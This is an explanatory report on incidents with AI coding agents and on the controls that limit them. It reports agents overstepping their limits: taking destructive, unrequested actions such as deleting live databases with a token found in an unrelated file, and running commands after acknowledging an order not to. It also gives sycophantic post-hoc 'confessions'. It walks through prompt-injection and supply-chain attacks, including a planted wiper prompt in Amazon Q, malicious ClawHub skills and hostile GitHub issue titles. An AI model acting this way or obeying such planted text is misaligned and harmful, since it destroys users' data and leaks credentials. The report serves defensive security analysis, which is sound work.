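# Incidents with autonomous AI coding agents and model-hosting platforms, and the controls that could contain them

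## What a coding agent can do, and where limits can be set

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls online services in a loop to complete a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both of which can run on a developer's own computer. A chatbot without such tools returns only text, which a person has to copy somewhere before it has any effect. A coding agent acts directly on real files and, where it has access, on real servers, which makes it useful but also makes its mistakes more damaging. Incidents since 2025 include the deletion of a live database at PocketOS, a software company, and an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where people publish models and datasets.

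The usual way to protect a computer system from a program that might do harm is to restrict what the program can access. A coding agent can be restricted at several points, and these restrictions vary greatly in strength. Some are only requests to the model, while others apply regardless of what the model outputs.

### One task through the loop

When a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal in a project folder and asks it to fix the failing tests, the request goes first to the harness. The harness is the program around the model that gives the model information, carries out its actions and applies permission rules. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

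The harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) says that OpenAI's harness includes standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of the file and network limits in force, any instructions the user keeps on file, the current folder, and then the request itself. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out a single action. Here the first tool call would probably be to run the test suite. Nothing has happened on the machine yet, because the model has only produced text that names a command.

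Claude Code then checks the call against its rules. According to Anthropic, it goes through the rules that forbid calls first, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow calls, and it applies the first rule that matches. If the settings require a person's decision, the harness shows an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse the call before it runs. For a test run, the prompt contains the command and a one-line description. The developer can allow the command once, allow all commands of that kind from now on, hand such decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse.

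After approval, the harness passes the command to the operating system, which starts a new process under the developer's account. The test suite is itself a program that loads the project's code and may start other programs or contact a database, and the harness can't see any of this. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that application-level checks in general can inspect a tool call beforehand but lose visibility and control once a subprocess takes over. So a developer who approves "run the tests" approves whatever the test files contain at that moment, including code the agent has just written.

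The harness then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In the same example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent then reads the error, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and reruns the tests. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, so checking each one takes a lot of reading.

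### Why the agent has so much access

Operating systems mostly grant access by account. A process that starts from the developer's terminal belongs to the developer, and it can open whatever the developer can open. Anthropic puts it bluntly: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a working machine that covers the project, but also other projects, the keys for logging in to servers, the network, and any tokens lying about in configuration files. A token in this sense is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission, much like a password. (The word also means the small unit of text that a language model processes.)

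An agent that runs under a user's account has that account's access, whether or not its task needs it. Security engineers call this ambient authority. For example, an agent repairing a test needs the source files and a test runner. It rarely needs the key to the live server, but the key may be in the same home folder, where the agent could read it.

A coding agent is useful because it works with the compilers, package managers and version-control tools already on the machine. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, observe that harnesses deliberately reuse the host's general-purpose programs instead of defining a closed set of instructions of their own. As a result, the operating system has trouble telling the agent apart from anything else the developer runs. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, encountered this problem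 in a research code for fluid flow, where the compiler had to read certain proprietary files that the agent was not allowed to read. Both ran under one account, with the compiler as a child process of the agent's own shell, so the two reads looked the same at the file level.

An agent can misuse this access without any attacker if it misreads a task or the model produces a bad output. It can also misuse it because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction. NVIDIA considers this the primary threat to coding agents and says the text can arrive through code repositories, proposed changes, project histories and replies from connected services. The model receives all of this material as text in the same prompt as the developer's request. Hegelich and colleagues connect this with what Norm Hardy in 1988 called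 the confused deputy, a program that acts for two parties with authority from each and cannot keep the two authorities apart. In both cases, the access the agent already has limits the damage it can do.

### Least privilege and default denial

The standard remedy dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Two of them apply directly to coding agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the access the job requires. The main reason for it was to limit the damage from accidents, since a program with little access can do little damage when it goes wrong. It also leaves fewer programs to audit afterwards.

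The other principle, which they called fail-safe defaults and credited to E. Glaser, is now better known as default denial. The system denies all access except what it lists as permitted. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit something, a program stops working and somebody complains. In a system that instead lists what is forbidden, a missing entry doesn't stop anything from working, so the gap can stay open until someone uses it.

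Over five weeks, Roy revised a list of forbidden commands four times, and it grew from 14 rules to 586, although it was meant to guard just two locations. The last revision added no new command names but corrected an omission: fifteen commands already on the list were blocked for a protected folder but not for a single protected file. This is one person's deployment, but the problem is general because a list of prohibitions permits whatever its author left out. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely invert the 1975 default, because they have access to files, credentials and the network from installation and then read untrusted text.

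### The places for a limit

| Limit | Who enforces it | Can the model disregard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt or a project file | Nobody | Yes |
| Approval prompt | The harness holds the call; a person decides | No, but the person can approve a harmful call |
| Action classifier | The harness holds the call; a second model decides | No, but the second model can misjudge |
| Permission rule | The harness, by matching the requested call | No, but the same action in another form may not match |
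| Scoped credential | The service that receives the request | No, unless a broader credential is within reach |
| Sandbox with egress control | The operating system or virtual machine, often with a network proxy | No, short of a flaw or a gap in coverage |
| Backup or other means of undoing | Whoever controls the copy | It prevents nothing; an agent may be able to delete a copy within its reach |

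An instruction such as "do not touch the live database" affects what the model attempts, but not what the harness permits. Anthropic says this of both prompts and project instruction files. When a session grows too long for the model's input, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. Codex describes its file and network restrictions to the model in words, as Bolin shows, and the operating system enforces them separately. After an incident, it matters a good deal whether a limit was enforced in this way or only described to the model.

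Approval prompts and action classifiers control when an agent must ask for approval. A lecture at UT Austin usefully separates this from what the agent can access. An action classifier is a second model that allows or blocks each tool call in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* works this way for Codex. When the agent requests something outside its boundary, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it, and the boundary stays the same. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions use a classifier by default, so a developer who changes no settings no longer sees a prompt for most actions.

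Permission rules are firmer, since the harness applies them regardless of the model's reasoning. But a rule about a command matches the text of the command, and the same program can be started in other ways, so Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The rules are also usually stored in files, and an agent that can write to those files can loosen its own limits. NVIDIA wants such files closed to the agent, with no option for the user to approve an exception.

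A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts what code can read, write or contact. The restrictions apply to every process inside it, however the process started. Egress control is the part that limits which network destinations the code can contact. Anthropic argues that file and network restrictions are not much use without each other, because a compromised agent with unrestricted network access can send out the keys it finds, and one with unrestricted file access can break out of the sandbox and regain network access. According to OpenAI, Codex starts with network access off and, on a local machine, typically confines the agent to the current project folder.

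Sandboxes differ in how far they separate code from the host. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host and other containers. A serious flaw in that kernel can let code escape the container. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code that compromises that kernel must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

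A sandbox may also not cover every tool an agent uses. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files run inside the harness under permission rules. The University of Vermont warns its staff that both paths lead to the same sensitive files and that a control on one does not necessarily cover the other. Bolin notes that Codex likewise does not sandbox tools from outside servers that a user connects to it. Roy classified fifteen ways protected contents might reach the agent in one deployment. The sandbox and the permission rules both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, the rules alone covered one, and neither covered the remaining five. Roy did this without a second reviewer and saw only two of the fifteen refused in practice, so the count shows what these mechanisms can be configured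 to block but is little evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

A sandbox cannot control what a request does after it leaves the machine. If the agent may contact a database provider, what it can do there depends on its credential. A scoped credential is valid only for stated operations, resources and environments, and usually for a limited time. The provider enforces those terms, so an agent with a credential for the test database cannot use it to delete the live database by mistake. In a stricter arrangement, the agent never receives the credential. A service outside the sandbox, called a mediator, holds it and carries out only approved requests.

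Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic says these copies cover only file edits, and that there is no equivalent for actions on remote databases, online services or deployments. Those need their own backups, preferably stored where the agent can't delete them with any credential available to it.

### Platforms that open strangers' files

A model-hosting platform, which stores, processes and distributes models and datasets that its users upload, has a version of the same problem. To preview a dataset or check a model, the platform has to open a file made by someone it knows little about. Some file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Even a file in a format meant to hold only data can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

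A processing worker is the machine or container that does this work. Like a coding agent, it takes in material that an outsider controls, and it may hold credentials and network access that the outsider wants. Saltzer and Schroeder called the nearest classical problem confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release the data. Instructions and human approval, two of the limits available to a developer, are of little use here because instructions don't constrain a malicious file and no person can approve every upload. The platform has to rely on sandboxes, narrow credentials and egress control, and it has to isolate each worker from the rest of its systems.

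### What the evidence can show

Documentation describes how a control should work, but it takes a test or an incident to show whether it does. Much of what is known about incidents comes from post-mortems, the accounts that organisations write after a failure. The organisation usually has the logs, so a good post-mortem can identify which limits were only instructions, which were enforced and which failed. It cannot show how common the failure is, because post-mortems don't count the sessions in which nothing broke. Concerns about customers and lawyers may also influence what the organisation writes.

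Affected users' accounts can appear sooner than a company's and include details the company would leave out, but users see only part of the system. If an account quotes the agent's explanation of what it did, that explanation calls for some caution, because the model generated it after the event and it is not a log of what caused the tool call.

Vendors can collect usage data that nobody else can. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer rejected 7 of 720 actions that would otherwise have interrupted a user for approval. These figures are informative about interruptions, but they do not show how many of the other 713 actions a careful person would have refused. OpenAI also chose the measure and sells the product. It notes that the ratios depend on the use and the settings.

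Experiments can compare several safeguards on the same case, which incidents don't allow, but the cases are invented. Hegelich and colleagues, a team led from a company, tested their own rule-based guard on 252 cases they had written themselves. It blocked 93.9% of attacks at first and all of them after an audit, without refusing any harmless call. A language model used as a judge blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the harmless calls. The judge was a small model that ran locally, so its result is weak evidence about the classifiers that vendors ship. The guard's perfect score after the audit mostly shows that the team fixed the problems it had found, since it had already seen the cases.

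## Incident reports: coding agents that deleted live data

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The case is unusually well documented because PocketOS and Railway, which hosted the database, each published a long account, though the two disagree in places. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted his on X the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied the following Tuesday in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

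### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was built into Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers test changes before they reach production, the copy customers use.

According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, in which a key or password did not match what a service expected. The agent set about deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, where a developer would normally correct the setting or ask a colleague. To delete the volume, it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the company requests. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete data.

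The agent then sent a single request. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with the backups stored with it. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that he was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds in another case. A person who only watches an agent work at that speed will usually see the damage after it is done.

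The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The billing system kept charging some newer customers who had no accounts in the restored database. Railway recovered the missing data soon afterwards.

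Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page both give the date as the 24th. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies instead that it happened on the day of Crane's post.

It is less clear how a task in staging destroyed production data. Abdelwahab describes the target as a production volume. The agent later called it a staging volume and said it had not checked whether both environments shared the volume's ID. The agent may have picked the wrong volume, or the two environments may have been less separate than PocketOS believed. Either way, the boundary between staging and production did not apply to this request, because the request identified the volume by its ID and the token was valid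 for everything in the account.

### The rules the agent had

Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own instructions to the prompt. The agent's explanation quotes two of these rules, one never to guess (worded with an expletive) and one never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. (Git is the program most developers use to track versions of their code.) Crane says the quotations are consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his own project rules, and he concludes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously."

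Both safeguards were text in the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them. The second was also worded too narrowly. It is about git, and its examples are git operations, but the agent sent a web request to a hosting company. Deleting a database plainly falls under the rule's purpose, and the agent made that connection in its explanation, but the wording doesn't cover it. Later in his post, Crane paraphrases the rule as one against destructive operations in general, which is broader than the text he quotes. Even if Cursor had turned the quoted sentence into a strictly enforced permission rule, a rule that matches git commands would have let the request through.

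The rule against guessing is broad enough, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it. A harness can check which command a model has requested, but not whether the model had good grounds for requesting it.

Cursor also advertises limits that the harness would apply. Crane quotes its documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy production environments. Cursor recommends human approval for privileged operations, and its Plan Mode is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane does not say which of these he had switched on, or whether Cursor asked for approval before the destructive command or he had set it to run such commands automatically. This is the largest gap in the public record of the case, because without these details readers cannot tell whether an enforced control failed or was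 not in use.

Cursor could probably fill that gap from its records, but does not seem to have done so. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), after the data had been recovered.

Crane cites an earlier case in which one of Cursor's own controls failed. He writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" after an agent had deleted files and terminated running processes. The user had typed an instruction to run nothing, and the agent had acknowledged it and then run more commands. If Crane reports this correctly, a written instruction and a software restriction both failed in the same session, though the restriction had a bug that engineers could find and fix.

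### What the "confession" can show

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its full reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not verified this or read Railway's documentation, and should have asked first. It ended with a list of principles it said it had violated. Crane treats the reply as close to conclusive and describes it as "the agent on the record, in writing."

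But the question came from a founder who had just lost his database, and the session already contained the rules and the request that had deleted the volume. A language model can use the question and that record to write a fluent admission, whether or not the admission describes what led to the tool call. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot can't confess to anything, and asks why anyone who had just seen it make a major mistake would trust it to assign blame. Live Science reports that earlier studies found agents producing sycophantic text to appease their users.

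Parts of the reply are still useful because other records can confirm them. The project file and Cursor's prompt show what the rules were. The user's messages show whether anyone asked for a deletion, and the log of tool calls shows whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. There is no similar record to confirm the agent's statement "I guessed."

The same caution applies to the agent's motive, which both sides describe. Crane writes that the agent deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch, and Abdelwahab writes that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. A log could show that the mismatch came before the deletion, but not that the deletion was meant to solve it. Railway would have seen the request but presumably not the session that produced it, so its agreement with Crane about the motive adds little.

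### What Railway's server checked

Railway does not dispute that its API did what the agent asked. Abdelwahab explains that when a program proves its identity and requests an operation, the API runs it. Scripts that test and deploy software overnight have long relied on this because no one is there to answer questions. The agent sent a valid token, so the API handled its request the same way.

A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The API, which programs used, had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the agent had called an old endpoint (an address at which the API accepts requests) that lacked the delay.

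Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one was "effectively root," with power over everything. Abdelwahab replied that a customer could create a token for an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. (Apps acting for a user could also log in separately, with permissions the user had granted.) PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

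Crane therefore seems to have been wrong about environments and projects, though Railway's own design encouraged the mistake. He seems to have been right about operations, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for these tokens restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, presumably including those of its live services. A token restricted to the production environment would have been enough for that, but it could probably still have deleted the production volume.

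They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups," and argues that a copy stored with the original is hardly a backup. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up any, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Crane was right about what he could restore himself, but Railway did have a way to recover the rest, which he had doubted.

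Both accounts come from interested parties. Crane wrote during the crisis, after contacting lawyers, and urged readers to reconsider using Railway. He also contradicts himself, quoting a reply from Cooper and later writing that Cooper had not responded publicly. Abdelwahab's post advertises Railway's newer tools. He claims that one of them, a server that gives agents a fixed set of operations and short-lived tokens, makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS found a token on the user's machine and went directly to the API. An agent could still do this with the new server available if such a token remained on the machine.

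Crane's choices also mattered, although they were less reckless than some reports suggest. He ran an agent under an account that could read a forgotten token, and the token gave access to production. This is a typical case of ambient authority, which is harder to notice than a deliberate grant because nobody has to approve it. Crane says he never decided to give the agent access to production, although Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames such a decision. He could, however, have kept a recent backup outside the volume, and Railway's documentation gave him a reason to.

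### A code freeze, a home folder and a new laptop

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which a team agrees to make no changes to its software, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Replit's chief executive responded to the incident, and the agent wrote an apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part."

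At Replit, the agent was able to delete live data during a declared freeze because it still had write access to the database. The model was wrong to issue the command, but whoever arranged its access had left it able to change live data when nothing was supposed to change. Making its connection read-only until the freeze ended would have blocked the deletion. People on a team can usually be relied on to respect an announced freeze, which may be why nobody thought to enforce it.

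The same issue is less obvious when an agent deletes files on a developer's own computer, because the user may have turned on a setting that sounds like an enforced limit. In *Cursor just deleted itself + github + more*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes asking the agent to remove an unwanted skill (a package of instructions for agents), which had added about 40 folders. The agent deleted the user's entire Windows home folder and left nothing in the recycle bin. The user had turned on "File-Deletion Protection" and "External-File Protection," which are both off by default, and concluded that the agent could still delete files through the terminal.

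This is one person's unverified report, but another thread makes the explanation plausible. In *More deleting my files*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff replied that a user can restrict file deletion in the settings, but that this "doesn't always work as the model might delete files in another way." In the home-folder case, the model deleted far more than the user asked for, and the protection apparently did not cover the terminal. The user had good reason to think the protection was complete, since people are more likely to trust a setting with "protection" in its name than an instruction in a prompt, which they have some reason to suspect the model may ignore.

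A reply in a third thread, *Cursor delete files*, again apparently from staff, describes a stronger arrangement in which the user keeps both protections on and lets the agent automatically run only commands on a read-only list. According to the reply, the agent then can't run a destructive shell command by itself. The list applies default denial to the terminal, so it also stops the agent from automatically running many harmless commands. The reply describes how the settings should work, but it doesn't prove that they do, since it answered a user who was still reporting deleted files.

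Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website when he noticed it destroying the live environment of his existing site, including the network, the services and a database with years of course data. The cause was a small human mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the automation with the wrong information about which systems were real and which were safe to delete. It erased the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

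Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes from start to finish. That fairly describes his part in the failure. But the agent also went ahead with a large deletion without establishing what it was deleting, and his access allowed it to delete production without a separate step. If he had reviewed the list of things to be deleted before the agent acted, he might have recognised his own live site on it. An instruction not to touch production would have helped less, because the information about what counted as production was wrong.

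### Was the model at fault, or the infrastructure?

There is a good case for blaming the model at PocketOS, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent used a key from an unrelated file to carry one out. A human contractor would struggle to excuse doing the same. Cooper leaned toward this view when he described the incident to ABC News as the work of a "rogue customer AI," although he mentioned the token's full permissions and the missing delay in the same statement.

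Crane anticipated the suggestion that a better model or firmer instructions would solve the problem, and pointed out that he was already running Anthropic's flagship with explicit safety rules, more or less as the vendors recommended. Newer models don't seem to have eliminated the problem either. Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. The Russian headline quotes the model's message to the developer: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." A single press report can't show how often this happens, and Opus 5 may well make the mistake less often than its predecessor. But a lower error rate would not protect the database when an error does occur.

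Crane called Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were built into the system and affected every customer with live data there. He wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message or an email. This would probably have saved his database, but it would also have interrupted every script that deletes a volume for a legitimate reason, which is a real drawback for a hosting company. A delay before the final deletion avoids most of that disruption, because the script can continue and the owner can still reverse a mistake.

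Blaming the infrastructure has its limits too. The request had a valid token and looked just like one Crane might have sent on purpose, so Railway's server could not have detected the mistake. A delay also protects only against the operations it covers. A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes would have made no difference if the agent had connected to the database and overwritten three months of reservations with wrong values.

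The model's error led the agent to attempt a deletion, but one attempt was enough to take three months of bookings away from PocketOS's customers because of the token, the immediate deletion and the location of the backups. Those three conditions are more useful to someone running an agent today than the model's error, because a company can check them before anything goes wrong. Crane could not have predicted what request the model would make that Friday. He could have searched his files for tokens, though that only helps if the search finds them all. Even if he had missed one, a nightly copy with another provider, under a credential that was not on the machine, would have limited the loss to about a day's bookings.

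## Incident reports: attackers who turned coding agents to their own ends

At PocketOS, the agent misused its access by mistake, with no attacker involved. An attacker can make an agent misuse its access on purpose in three ways. Malware already on a developer's machine can start the agent installed there and give it tasks. Hostile text in a public comment or an add-on can reach an agent that is working for somebody else. Or the attacker can open an ordinary customer account with the provider and use the agent against other people's systems. The controls that help differ considerably between these cases. Some of the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks with real victims.

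### Malware that used the agents already installed

Nx is an open-source build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week by its makers' count. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the registry from which most JavaScript developers download packages. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' post-mortem, writes that a script ran as soon as a developer installed one of these versions. It searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. The repository appeared under the victim's own account, according to the maintainers' advisory, which The Hacker News (2025) quotes. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, say the malware used the AI tools for reconnaissance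 and theft, and call this one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to do so. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust.)

The agents had the same access as their users. Approval prompts do little to stop a program running under the developer's account from misusing the agent, because the program can start the agent with any settings the developer could have chosen, including settings that skip the prompts.

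On 27 August, Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025) put the number of people affected at 1,400 or more. BeyondMachines cites researchers at the security firm Wiz, who found over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files. From 28 August, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the attackers logged in with stolen tokens and made some of their victims' private repositories public. None of these figures separates what the agents found from what the script found on its own, and Strumpflohner says only that the script "attempted" to use the agents. Even without them, the script could read everything the developer could. Nx therefore shows that malware will try to use an agent if it finds one, but it is weak evidence that the agents made the theft worse.

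The attackers had got into Nx through GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as someone proposing a change. One of Nx's jobs handled the titles of proposed changes unsafely, so commands hidden in a title would run. This gave the attackers access to the token Nx used to publish on npm, and no language model was involved in the break-in.

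The malicious versions lacked the signature that links a package to its build pipeline, which helped the maintainers recognise them. But npm installs unsigned packages, so the missing signature did not block installation, and the packages stayed available for four hours. To protect its releases, Nx has since replaced its stored token with authentication tied to the pipeline, and a person must now approve each release with a second factor. It also no longer runs jobs for outside contributors without approval. To protect developers' own machines, Strumpflohner suggests keeping fewer secrets in plain text, which would have left the script and the agents with less to find.

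### A planted prompt in Amazon Q

A month before the Nx attack, someone put hostile instructions into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The extension had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). SC Media reports that a person claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had submitted a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter." They then added a prompt that went out to users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The prompt told the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts, as a kind of system cleaning, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

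If the prompt had worked, the agent would have had access to the developer's files and any cloud credentials. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, and changed nothing in any customer's systems. AWS traced the break-in to an overly broad GitHub token in its build configuration. It replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

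This was a real attack. It had no confirmed victims because the attacker made a mistake; no safeguard on users' machines stopped it. Keeping an agent away from strangers' files would not have kept out the hostile text, because it arrived in an official update.

Separately from the July attack, researchers have shown that Amazon Q was also vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged demonstrations in which a user had the agent open a malicious file, using commands that could run without confirmation.

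### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an agent that people often connect to their email, messages and calendars. Its users add abilities by installing skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February 2026. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

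Other counts are higher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites Antiy CERT, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Koi reported a lower figure eleven days later, which is hard to explain unless the two teams used different criteria or one of them included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

A typical ClawHavoc skill offered something popular, such as video summaries or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Its professional-looking documentation listed an extra program to install first, which stole passwords, browser data, wallets and login keys. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found such a fake prerequisite in 607 of them. It concludes that most of the sample is familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

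ClawHavoc seems to be a less clear example of a hijacked agent than the headlines suggest. The published counts don't distinguish cases where the agent read a skill's instructions and installed the program from cases where the skill tricked the user into installing it by hand. The attacker used the agent only in the first case. A few skills did target the agent directly. One, disguised as a weather tool, sent out the contents of the agent's configuration file, which could contain credentials.

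According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can act through every account the agent is logged in to. It is unclear how many people lost data, because Koi and Antiy counted skills rather than victims and the attackers had inflated the download figures.

Publishing on ClawHub had required only one file and an account more than a week old. After the disclosure, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every published skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the marketplace now blocks skills flagged as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill changes. OpenClaw's maintainers said that scanning was "not a silver bullet," since a well-hidden prompt could still get through. According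 to Unit 42, ClawHub has removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious, and on 1 June 2026 it announced a partnership with NVIDIA for further screening. Scanning lowers the chance of installing a malicious skill, but any skill that passes still gets all of the agent's access.

### Agents that read public comments

A build pipeline is the set of automated jobs that test and publish software. Some projects now run a coding agent as one of these jobs, to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write text that the agent reads.

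Cline, a company that makes a coding agent of the same name, added such a job on 21 December 2025. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains that Claude analysed each new issue (a bug report or request that anyone can file) and could run shell commands while doing so. The job could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. However, GitHub lets all the jobs in a repository share a cache, a store of files that saves them from repeating work, and a nightly job with access to Cline's publishing credentials used the same cache. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that made the agent run commands to tamper with the cache, then wait for the nightly job to load the altered files.

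The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable jobs within half an hour. It also began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so nobody noticed that the exposed one still worked. On 17 February an unknown party used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. It was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

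Khan did not carry out this attack. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, he says he tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test and used it before he published. The dates support this. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but the vulnerable job no longer existed by then, so the token had probably been stolen earlier.

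Cline reports that nobody accessed user data and that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The second claim understates the risk. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but these users had not chosen to install an agent with broad access to their machines, and Koi had reported hundreds of malicious skills for it less than three weeks earlier. The attacker could also have used the same token to publish something worse.

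Rizwan described Cline's original design as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." Cline has since removed the agent from its pipeline, and any future automation there will be read-only and have no shell. When Cline replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one has stopped working, a simple check that would have prevented the February release.

Other coding agents have the same weakness as Cline. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that in April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University demonstrated it on pipeline agents from three vendors. They placed instructions in titles and comments on GitHub, and the agents extracted credentials and published them in places such as GitHub's logs. With Copilot, a victim first had to assign the malicious issue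 to the agent, while the other two agents started automatically. OffSeq's notice of the same title records no known attacks that used the method.

All three vendors confirmed the findings, but their fixes were partial. Google added more instructions to its agent's prompt, but nothing forces the agent to follow them. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one command used in the demonstration. Guan argues that it should instead have allowed only the tools a security review needs. GitHub classified the issue as a known limitation of its architecture.

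### Untrusted text, secrets and a way out

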